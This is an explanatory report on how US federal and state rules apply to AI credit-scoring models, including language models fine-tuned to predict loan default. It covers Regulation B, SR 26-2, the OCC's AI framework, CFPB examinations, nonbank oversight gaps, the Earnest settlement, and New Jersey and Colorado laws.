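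The same duty would apply to a credit model that another bank had fine-tuned and shared.

### What a lender loses by failing

The definition's only purpose is to determine whether a system may consider age, according to BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*. A lender may lawfully use a system that doesn't meet the definition, but that system falls under the narrower rule for judgmental systems. These may use age to judge, for example, whether an applicant near retirement will have enough income to finish repaying a long loan.

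If the bank's model passed, the bank could add age to the template, and the model could rate a 23-year-old as riskier than a 45-year-old with an otherwise identical file. But the model must treat the age of an applicant who is 62 or older at least as favorably as any younger age. A lender using a scorecard can check this in the table of points. In a language model, the effect of age can depend on everything else in the file, so the bank would have to rerun each older applicant's file with a range of younger ages. If the model gave a 68-year-old a 14% chance of default, but 12% when the bank changed her age to 45, the bank could not lawfully refuse her for exceeding a 13% cut-off.

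The bank can avoid all this by leaving age out, as its template does. Failing the test would then cost it nothing.

The test therefore does little to protect applicants from a bad model. If the bank's model predicted default no better than a coin toss, the bank could still comply with Regulation B by accurately telling the applicant which factors in her score led to the refusal.

### What the bank regulators' guidance covers

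The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. The new wording fits bad loans better than unfair refusals, although a bank also loses some profit when it wrongly refuses good customers.

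Suppose a larger bank, with $50 billion in assets, uses boosted trees to decide on car loans. Under SR 26-2, it would first judge how much the model matters, based on the size of the loan book and the model's purpose. Because the model decides who gets a loan, it deserves closer checks than one that forecasts help desk calls. The bank would normally validate it before first use. If an urgent need made that impossible, the bank would tell users about the model's limitations and restrict or closely watch its use in the meantime.

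To validate a model, the bank first examines its design, including the choice of data and the assumptions behind it. For boosted trees, it may be impractical to justify the formula from theory, and the agencies accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with another model may work better. The bank could run SHAP on the trees and compare their predictions with those of its old scorecard. It then compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did, as in the table of score bands above. Validation continues after launch with monitoring, because a change in the economy or in who applies can make old patterns unreliable.

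The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough influence to get them fixed. If a reviewer finds that 15% of borrowers in the riskiest approved band are defaulting, a sales manager should not be able to keep the existing cut-off just to meet a lending target.

The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2011 version, SR 11-7, which expected banks to review every model at least once a year. Banks can now choose the timing according to the model and its use. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually. The agencies also now judge validation by its rigor, not by the reviewers' position in the organization. That is sensible for a small bank without a separate validation department, but it makes it easier for people to review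 their colleagues' work too leniently.

The guidance also now defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It should still cover a scorecard that adds up points, because the lender derives those points statistically. A rule that refuses everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years probably isn't covered, even if it turns away more applicants than the scorecard does.

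On the same day, the OCC withdrew several documents, including *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The 1997 guidance dealt specifically with scorecards, and its appendix covered compliance as well as safety and soundness. SR 26-2 is general guidance for any kind of model and does not discuss credit scoring separately.

### Vendor models and in-house models

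A bank remains responsible for validating a model it buys. The vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but under SR 26-2 the bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank can hire outsiders to validate the model. It should also monitor the model's results on its own customers and, if it customizes the model, document and justify the changes.

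Because Qwen is an open-weight model, the $4 billion bank has all of its parameters and can run any experiment on it. But the bank does not know exactly what text Alibaba trained the model on, and Alibaba has no obligation to answer its questions. A bank that buys a score cannot look inside the model, but its contract lets it demand answers from the vendor.

The guidance treats parameter values from a third party as a vendor product. If it covered generative AI, the bank would have to understand the downloaded model as far as it could and evaluate its own fine-tuning as a customization. The bank could test the fine-tuning by running the same 12,000 loans through Qwen before and after. If the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.72, the increase would show how much fine-tuning on the bank's own data had helped.

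A bank that runs a downloaded copy of the model also controls when the model changes. A vendor can update a hosted model, and the bank's validation would then describe a version no longer in use.

### How much force the guidance has

The agencies aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although the OCC's bulletin applies to all community banks and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the FDIC supervises. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because it does things community banks traditionally do not.

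The $4 billion bank could argue either way about that exception. A fine-tuned language model is complex, but if the bank has $200 million in personal loans outstanding, they are only 5% of its assets, and personal loans are ordinary business for a community bank. It could reasonably conclude that its usual internal controls are enough.

Even the largest banks do not have to follow the guidance. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC's regulations bar examiners from formally criticizing a bank for failing to comply with guidance, but allow them to cite guidance as an example of good practice. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

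The exclusion of generative AI and agents matters most for the bank in the example. The footnote containing the exclusion leaves controls on such models to a bank's own risk management, so the bank chooses its own standard of proof for a fine-tuned language model.

Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the exclusion leaves banks to govern the riskiest and least understood systems themselves, and asked that the agencies reverse it. State attorneys general also want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

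The case for the exclusion is that the old guidance suited conventional statistical models, and banks that tried to apply it to language models were slowed by uncertainty. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that argument but faults the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it. That criticism seems right for credit models. If a language model returns a probability, a bank can test it against past loans the same way it tests boosted trees, so at least the parts of SR 26-2 on outcomes and monitoring would have fitted it unchanged.

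According to the article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had also found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This does not mean that banks had to obey it, because the Act defines rules broadly so that agencies send them to Congress, and the definition can include nonbinding guidance.

In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative AI and agents. Goodwin still described it as forthcoming in May, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The request would only collect comments, so new guidance for generative credit models is probably a long way off.

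### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, its *Super Intelligence* framework for examiners. The OCC lists credit decisions first among the uses the framework covers. According to a footnote, the model risk principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more relevant to generative systems and agents.

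The framework has 16 components, including vendor risk, compliance, testing and audit. The OCC judges risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people watch it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

On that approach, the bank's language model should rank as fairly risky even though it only returns a number, because the bank's software uses that number to refuse loans without human review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other relevant factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how far it can explain the outcome and where the model came from.

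The law firm also explains the two kinds of human control in the framework. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews each output before the bank acts on it. For example, a loan officer might check every refusal before the letter goes out. With a "human on the loop", someone monitors the system and can step in. For example, a manager might look at refusal rates every Friday and could switch the model off. Our applicant would have a much better chance of getting a mistake corrected with a human in the loop.

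The components most relevant to proof are permissive:

| Component | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| Model risk management | Some of the existing principles may be useful, but a bank may adapt them to how often the model changes, whether its output varies, and its reliance on third parties |
| Testing | The amount, rigor and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is |
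| Monitoring | A bank may look for rare failures that cause serious harm as well as at average performance |
| Compliance | AI does not change a bank's legal duties, though it may make outcomes harder to explain and violations harder to detect |

Monitoring language models for rare failures is also useful, because a model with a good average AUC can still score a few applicants badly when their files contain an unusual phrase. The bank could search its records for applicants whose scores changed sharply when it reworded their files without changing the facts.

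However, the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). For community banks, examiners are to adjust their work to the bank's size, complexity and risk. The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State regulators have published a playbook for their own examiners, with questions to ask and documents to request, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

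Better Markets criticized the framework in a fact sheet in late November. Its main objection, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), is that the framework does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can claim that its processes are credible.

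The objection is partly unfair, because the framework mentions that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and includes explainability among the factors that affect risk. But the OCC does not tell examiners to reject a model that the bank cannot explain. The CFPB did reject such models in a 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn.

Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, complained that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Its governance component does say that they may name accountable executives and receive reports on important uses of AI. Basil's criticism is fairer if it concerns the word "may", since a bank's board is normally required to take responsibility for risk. Basil also found the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one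 and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to take) for AI, but the governance component suggests that a board may set one.

### Which document covers which model

| Model | Could it pass Regulation B's test? | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Is the OCC framework aimed at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boosted trees | Yes | Yes | No |
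| Fine-tuned language model that returns only a probability | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Language-model agent | Probably not | No | Yes |

Regulation B applies to all creditors, but the rules in the other two columns apply only to banks, and SR 26-2 is mainly for large ones. A nonbank lender that fine-tunes the same model has to consider only Regulation B.

The fine-tuned model's status is uncertain because SR 26-2 does not define "generative". The bank's software never generates text with the model. It uses only the estimated probability of default, which should be essentially the same every time for the same file. Used this way, the model is a statistical model that turns data into a number, as the guidance describes.

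On the other hand, the footnote excludes generative AI *models*, and Qwen is one whatever the bank does with it. The agencies' reason for the exclusion, that the technology is new and changing quickly, also applies whether Qwen writes paragraphs or returns a percentage. This reading fits the wording slightly better, but it has an odd consequence. LendNova's FinBERT, which Wealthsimple fine-tuned on credit records, is a type of language model designed to analyze text, not write it. SR 26-2 would probably cover a US bank's version of LendNova but not the $4 billion bank's Qwen model, although both read a credit file and return a probability of default.

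A bank could try to exploit the uncertainty by presenting its model as a sound statistical scoring system, so that it can use age under Regulation B, and as generative AI, so that it can avoid the standards in SR 26-2. The definitions are separate, so nothing prevents this, but it would look bad to an examiner. The bank would still have to defend its use of age with most of the evidence that SR 26-2 calls for.

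When a language model reads documents and a scorecard makes the decision, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model. It still affects the language model indirectly, because a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs. To validate the scorecard, the bank would have to check how often the language model misreads payslips.

### What regulators can still punish

Despite the limits on guidance, the agencies warn in a footnote to SR 26-2 that they may still act over "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If the bank gave our applicant false reasons, or used age in a system that had failed Regulation B's test, it would break the law no matter how its model worked. In June, American Banker published an argument that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI despite the agencies' silence on it. Harker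 (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

This reply is convincing for clear breaches of consumer law but weaker for a model that does not work very well. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for warnings and enforcement actions, to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Poor validation is largely a matter of process and documentation until it causes losses.

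Suppose the bank has $400 million in capital. The $202,500 it lost on its riskiest band of approved borrowers is about 0.05% of that, which an examiner could hardly call a material risk to the bank. If the model instead refused 1,000 people who would have repaid, the bank would miss about $900,000 in profit, but its accounts would show no loss because it never made the loans.

Regulators are still paying attention to banks' use of AI. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people familiar with the matter who described stronger efforts to contain the risks. The concern in the title is the stability of the financial system, which a community bank's personal loans are unlikely to threaten. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate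 Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because the limits could hinder the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

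## Which lenders does a federal examiner check?

The OCC examines the $4 billion bank whether or not anyone complains about its model. A company that made the same loans without a bank charter might never have a federal examination, although ECOA and the FCRA would apply to it in the same way. Examinations matter because outsiders can rarely see a violation. Our applicant cannot tell from her letter whether the reasons given are true, but an examiner can ask the lender to show how it chose them.

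### Who examines whom

| Lender | Who examines its finances | Who examines its compliance with ECOA and the FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with more than $10 billion in assets | OCC, FDIC or Federal Reserve | CFPB |
| Smaller bank | OCC, FDIC or Federal Reserve | The same agency |
| Credit union | National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | NCUA, or the CFPB above $10 billion |
| Nonbank mortgage or payday lender | No federal agency | CFPB |
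| Nonbank that makes ordinary personal loans | No federal agency | Usually no federal agency |

State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, as Pape reported, but those banks have a federal examiner too.

The largest banks have examiners on site for much of the year. Smaller ones get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are well run and have less than $3 billion in assets. The $4 billion bank would therefore expect a visit every year, though the examiners might not open its credit model, since personal loans are only 5% of its assets. They have also had more freedom to skip it since January 2026, when the OCC stopped requiring examiners to carry out activities at community banks beyond those required by statute or regulation, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

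The NCUA, which examines credit unions, has fewer tools. In a 2025 report on AI in finance, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the NCUA's guidance on models was too limited to show credit unions or the agency's own staff how to manage the risks of AI models. The guidance dated from 2016 and covered only models of interest rate risk, according to *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*, a summary by the trade group America's Credit Unions. GAO recommended that the NCUA extend the guidance to more kinds of model, and the agency generally agreed.

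GAO also found that the NCUA cannot examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, although bank regulators can examine those that serve banks. In 2015 GAO asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA that power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The gap is serious for a credit union that buys its scores from a vendor. It matters less for one that fine-tunes its own copy of Qwen, because the model, the fine-tuning data and the people who did the work are all inside the credit union, where the NCUA can examine them.

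Among nonbanks, the CFPB can examine mortgage and payday lenders of any size, and the larger car lenders. It can examine another nonbank only if it has reasonable cause to think the company puts consumers at risk, and it must first give the company a chance to respond. No federal model guidance applies to any of these lenders.

Nonbanks have a large share of both the mortgage and personal loan markets. They have made more than half of home-purchase loans in recent years, according to data that mortgage lenders report to the government. Personal loans have no equivalent public data, but the credit bureau TransUnion estimated that online lenders held 38% of unsecured personal loan balances at the end of 2018, banks 28% and credit unions 21%. Older finance companies presumably held most of the rest, which would put nonbanks at about half.

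Those figures are old. LendingClub and SoFi, two of the biggest online lenders, have since become banks and now have examiners. Other online lenders arrange for a partner bank to make the loan, which gives the bank's examiners at least indirect contact with the model.

### What examiners found in January 2025

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies, is the best public record of what happens when examiners test a credit model. It describes examinations of credit card and car lenders, some of which used machine learning.

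**Card lenders had not looked hard enough for fairer models.** The examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants in both card approvals and pricing, and traced part of the gap to the lenders' scoring models. They built alternative models with free, open-source software that adjusts a model to reduce disparities, without changing any lender's algorithm or credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully with comparable accuracy.

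The CFPB gives no figures for the gap or the accuracy, so outsiders cannot judge how good the alternatives were. The finding is plausible, since Alcarva got a similar result using data from a lender in southern Europe. The examiners told the lenders to search for their own alternatives, write down the business need each model serves, and set a benchmark for deciding whether an alternative meets that need. They did not order the lenders to adopt the examiners' alternatives. A lender whose stated need was to predict default accurately would have to measure how much accuracy each alternative lost and record why it chose its model.

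Some of the car lenders' models had over 1,000 input variables, including many that lenders have not traditionally used. The lenders had no process for reviewing these variables for fair lending risk before adding them. The examiners were concerned that variables could act as proxies for race or sex "individually or in combination". Combinations are harder to check, because 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs, too many for a compliance team to review by hand.

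The lenders also kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. Under that policy, they would have kept an input that raised a model's AUC from 0.7800 to 0.7801 even if it was one of the best predictors of an applicant's race. The examiners told the lenders to assess each input's connection to creditworthiness before using it.

The $4 billion bank could do this for the few facts in its template. If it added free text, such as an applicant's comments or bank statement descriptions, the check would become much harder because there would be no fixed list of variables to review.

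**Car lenders could not show that the reasons they gave for refusing loans were true.** They had not validated the method they used to pick those reasons when a model's score led to a refusal, and the examiners told them to test it. The CFPB did not prescribe a test, but a lender could offer evidence like FinRegLab's experiments, which changed the named factors and counted how many refusals turned into approvals.

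These findings are limited as evidence. The CFPB names no lender, and it uses the plural even when a finding may concern only one. It reports weak compliance systems but does not say that any particular applicant received false reasons, and it mentions no penalties. The lenders had begun to search for alternatives, and examiners were still reviewing their reports on refusal reasons.

Still, the lenders were under federal supervision and presumably had larger compliance departments than a community bank. If they had not tested their explanations, there is little reason to assume that smaller lenders have.

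An examiner could repeat only some of this work today. Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but it now bars a neutral input only when the lender intends it as a proxy. It also no longer contains the effects test, which was the basis for the search for fairer models.

The CFPB has also said that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision. An April 2025 staff memo ruled out bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. The examiners began their work on the card lenders with that kind of assessment.

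FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* says that a national bank that could not persuade examiners to reconsider such a finding used to face a lower compliance rating, costly remedies and possibly a referral to the Justice Department. It calls the change good for AI in lending, arguing that a black box is always in trouble if regulators want every disparity fully explained. But the effects test required lenders to justify a disparity, not to explain all of it, and the card examinations suggest that lenders could often reduce one without much loss.

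### What has happened to the CFPB

The CFPB, which did this work, lost 679 staff, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, all through retirements and voluntary departures, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026). The CFPB has proposed to cut 1,152 posts, or 67% of its workforce, but the plan is held up in court. These figures imply that it had about 1,700 staff in January 2025 and would have fewer than 600 after the cuts.

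A 2025 statute, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, also cut the maximum that the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's past operating expenses. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, calls the cut a durable constraint because it does not depend on how the staffing lawsuits end.

GAO found that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases because they did not fit its new priorities. It has since started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously.

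The CFPB resumed examinations in the spring of 2026. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the agency had picked about 70 companies for the year, half the usual number. The CFPB supervises roughly 200 large banks and credit unions and thousands of nonbanks, so most will not be examined that year. More than half of the spring examinations ended in an "expedited review", meaning that examiners found at most minor lapses. Such reviews used to be rare because the agency chose the companies it considered riskiest.

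Austin Hinkle, a former lawyer in the supervision division, told Gillison that the leadership may have either picked the wrong companies or told staff to back off when they found violations. Gillison's sources favor the second explanation. They said the leadership had made clear that thorough scrutiny was unwelcome and that examiners' jobs were at risk. The administration argues that oversight had become too burdensome and was hurting lending, and that examiners should focus on core risks. Consumer advocates dispute this.

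Nonbanks have the most to gain from the CFPB's new priorities. The CFPB said in 2025 that it would focus mostly on banks, which already have other examiners, and shift toward mortgages and redress for military service members. According to GAO, it will also give low priority to institutions over which states have and use "ample" authority, but the CFPB has not defined "ample." It has also stopped taking part in examinations that several states run together. A nonbank lender cannot be sure whether the CFPB plans to examine it, and neither can the state that might otherwise step in.

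Outsiders can also see less of what the CFPB does. It declined to meet GAO's auditors for their earlier review in January 2026. For the December report, it answered many of their questions, but not those about trends in supervision. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that the agency had removed supervisory reports from its website, along with more than a decade of consumer guidance and other public records.

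### What bank examiners are asking

Bank regulators have moved in the opposite direction, at least in the questions they ask. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report of 12 June 2026, based on three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. The sources said that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

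The regulators ask who oversees automated systems, how banks protect client data, whether a system can access data it was not meant to, and whether the bank can shut the system off. They also ask whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards.

The $4 billion bank can answer some of these questions well. Its model runs on the bank's own computers and receives only text that the bank's software writes. The bank could switch the model off and go back to a scorecard if it had kept one up to date. The vendor question doesn't fit the bank's situation well, because Alibaba has no obligation to answer the bank's questions.

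Sexton's account includes no questions about whether refusal reasons are accurate or whether a fairer model exists. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, did raise the first point, telling Sexton's publication that a lender cannot explain a refusal with "The AI said so." He also expects examiners to request new kinds of records, such as transcripts of every call an AI tool has handled, and to search them with their own AI.

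Examiners can also ask about a model more easily than they can act on the answer. The regulators are relying on existing guidance and consumer law, and since August the OCC and the FDIC have set a higher threshold for formal criticism. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in April that the agencies should consider whether their guidance is "fit for the future". But Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it is not binding. A community bank that expects questions about its model next spring therefore has a reason to test it this winter, regardless of what the examiner could do about a bad answer.

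### Two controls on nonbank mortgage lenders

A nonbank that makes home loans faces two checks that a nonbank making personal loans does not. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of US mortgages, set conditions for the lenders they buy from, and both now have requirements on AI. Freddie Mac's took effect on 3 March 2026. A lender that uses AI or machine learning on loans it sells to Freddie Mac, or on loans whose payments it collects for Freddie Mac, must have written policies for identifying and managing the risks, monitor its systems, and audit them.

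Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac impose these requirements by contract, so they apply to nonbanks as well as banks. A lender that breaks them could have to buy loans back or lose the right to sell loans to the company, which would put many nonbanks out of business. The two companies can therefore put more pressure on a nonbank than a supervisor that never examines it. But they are mainly interested in loans that perform as promised. A wrongly refused applicant produces no loan for them to buy and has no contract with them to enforce.

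The requirements also affect whether a loan is refused less than they seem to, because lenders usually run applications for these loans through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's own underwriting software, which indicates whether the loan qualifies for sale. A model that a lender trains itself is more likely to affect the lender's prices, any stricter standards the lender adds, or loans the lender does not plan to sell to either company.

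The other check is a federal rule on automated valuation models, which estimate what a home is worth from data such as recent sales nearby. Congress asked for the rule in 2010, six agencies adopted it in 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders, banks or not, that use such a model to decide on a loan secured by the borrower's main home. They must have controls designed to:

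- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- test and review random samples
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

A valuation error can turn an approval into a refusal. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $248,000 against a home worth $310,000, or 80% of the home's value. If the valuation software estimates that the home is worth $280,000, the loan becomes 89% of the estimated value. She would probably have to pay for mortgage insurance, and the lender's credit model, which takes the percentage as an input, would rate her as riskier.

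The valuation rule sets no maximum error and lets lenders write their own controls, but it still requires more of a nonbank's valuation software than any federal rule requires of the model that predicts whether the borrower will default. No federal rule requires the nonbank to test a random sample of its default predictions. The CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can all enforce the valuation rule against nonbanks, but only the CFPB has federal examiners.

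### The same model without a bank charter

If our applicant had gone to a nonbank with the same 60,000 past loans, fine-tuned copy of Qwen and 13% cut-off, the nonbank would have the same duties to her under ECOA and the FCRA, except that its letter's paragraph on discrimination would name the Federal Trade Commission instead of the OCC.

The difference is who might find a mistake. Suppose the software misreads 2% of application forms, the way it misread her five years in a job as five months. An OCC examiner who compared 50 refused applications with the text the model received would have a 64% chance of finding at least one such error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The examiner could then ask the bank to fix the software and to look for other people it had wrongly refused.

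No federal examiner would routinely pull those 50 files at the nonbank. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate and sue, but it has no examiners. The CFPB could send examiners if it first found that the company posed a risk to consumers, but it would probably need complaints to make that finding. An applicant who does not know that the lender misread her form would not know to complain. State licensing agencies may examine the company, depending on where it lends.

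The nonbank also has no federal supervisor checking that it stays financially sound. If its model misjudged the riskiest borrowers, as in the example where a band of approved loans defaulted at 15%, its investors and the banks that lend to it would notice the losses and might demand changes. Like Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, they would be unlikely to notice wrongly refused applicants, because those refusals cause them little visible loss.

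Examiners can more easily review a nonbank's lending when it lends through a partner bank. The bank makes the loans and is responsible for them, so its examiners can ask how it checks the nonbank's model. Federal bank regulators can also examine companies that perform services for banks. The nonbank's model would then get about as much scrutiny as the bank's own models.

In November 2026, Better Markets proposed independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every unfavorable credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. ECOA already entitles most refused applicants to an explanation if they ask for one, so the audits would add more than the guarantee, particularly if they covered nonbanks, because an auditor could pull the 50 files that no federal examiner sees.

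## What can states and refused applicants do?

State attorneys general can investigate lenders that federal agencies don't examine, and they can enforce their own states' consumer protection laws. A refused applicant can also sue, although she rarely has much evidence about the model the lender used.

### The Earnest settlement

The most direct state case against a lender's own credit model involved Earnest Operations, a nonbank that makes and refinances private student loans. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that Earnest would pay $2.5 million. The settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the model in unusual detail.

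Applications to Earnest went through up to three automated stages. Fixed "knockout rules" refused some applicants in the first two, and the last produced a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Earnest's original refinancing model was a scorecard, for which staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default.

Until September 2017, one of those variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because of how other students at their colleges had repaid their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, but the agreement does not give the size of the gap.

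Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, which had been inconsistent. Until 2018, underwriters could override the score, for example to give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and no written policy governed these exceptions. A model trained on past approvals learns such patterns too. The $4 billion bank avoids this particular problem because it trained its model on whether borrowers repaid.

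The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required a written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with fair lending rules, but its compliance officer never received one.

Earnest's refusal notices had the fault the CFPB had warned about. Employees picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and when the real reason was missing they picked another. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables the models used. Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the credit model had decided.

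Under the agreement, Earnest must:

- test its models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of the data, training algorithm, parameters and dates of use of each model
- keep records of each automated decision for four years
- adopt methods to ensure that its credit models are interpretable, and to check every reason on every notice
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank
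- set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms, and report to the attorney general each year for three years after a first review

These terms are stricter than the federal rules. Regulation B does not clearly require a lender to keep old versions of its model, but Earnest must record the parameters of each version it uses. No federal rule requires lenders to use interpretable models. However, the terms bind only Earnest, which denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

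The attorney general's claim that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA through its unequal effects would be harder to bring today, because the 2026 version of Regulation B rejects that theory. The federal change does not remove her claim that using the rate was also an unfair practice under the state's own Consumer Protection Act, and it does not affect the claim about false reasons.

### New Jersey, Colorado and California

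New Jersey has kept the disparate impact test that the CFPB dropped. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover lending institutions. Jaworski and Bernstein (2026), in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*, contrast the rules with the federal order of April 2025, which moved away from disparate impact.

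For home loans, the rules are tougher on lenders than the federal test was. Suppose the bank refuses 45% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants for home repair loans. Once an applicant shows this gap with real data, the bank must prove that its model serves a substantial, legitimate interest and that no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest too. Under HUD's federal rule, the applicant has to show that such an alternative exists.

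The state justified this partly on the ground that claimants lack insight into lenders' standards and automated tools, according to Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Issues Disparate Impact Regulations* (2025). A lender can meet the burden by showing which options it considered and why it chose the one it did. The bank would have this evidence if it had trained several versions of its model and recorded their approval rates, but would have little if it had trained only one.

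Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) notes that under New Jersey's rules a less discriminatory alternative need not be "equally effective", which worries lenders. A slightly less accurate model could therefore count as an alternative. But the rules contain little about lending. Their provisions on automated tools cover only employment, and their sections on burden of proof do not mention ordinary personal loans. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 4279* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would address the gap by letting certain consumers sue over the disparate impact of automated decisions.

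Colorado chose disclosure instead. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. The act drew a federal legal challenge and heavy industry criticism, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers lending, has no exemption for banks, and defines automated technology broadly enough to include an ordinary scorecard, but it does not require lenders to test for discrimination.

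If our applicant lived in Colorado, the bank would have to tell her beforehand that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of refusing her, it would have to explain the technology's role and how she could ask for more information, including the model's name and version and the kinds of data it used. The bank could put this explanation in its ECOA letter.

She could then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have the power to reverse the decision, and not simply defer to the model. This review could catch the bank's mistake of reading her five years in the job as five months. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind the model's output, so the bank would again have to work out what produced the 21%.

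The act also gives her a way to correct wrong personal data, including data that the lender itself recorded, which the FCRA gives her no way to correct. But this right depends on Colorado's general privacy law, which has exempted financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. The act removes only some of that law's exceptions, so the bank could argue that it owes her no correction process.

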